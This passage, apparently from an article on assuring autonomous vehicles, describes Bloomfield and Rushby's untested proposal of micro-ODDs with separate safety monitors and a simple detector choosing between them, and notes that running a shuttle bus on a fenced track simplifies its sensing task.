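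Engineers could also divide the operational design domain into much smaller ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby call micro-ODDs, and use a different monitor in each. Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway monitor could look further ahead and reduce speed. A separate detector would choose between the monitors, and engineers would have to assure it too. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector might be simple enough to work without AI, but they present the idea as an untested proposal.

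Designers can also change the task. A driverless shuttle bus that shares a street needs to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. On a fenced-off track, it might need only to detect that something is in the way, which a conventional sensor can do. The operator would have to pay for the track, and the bus could run only where the track goes.
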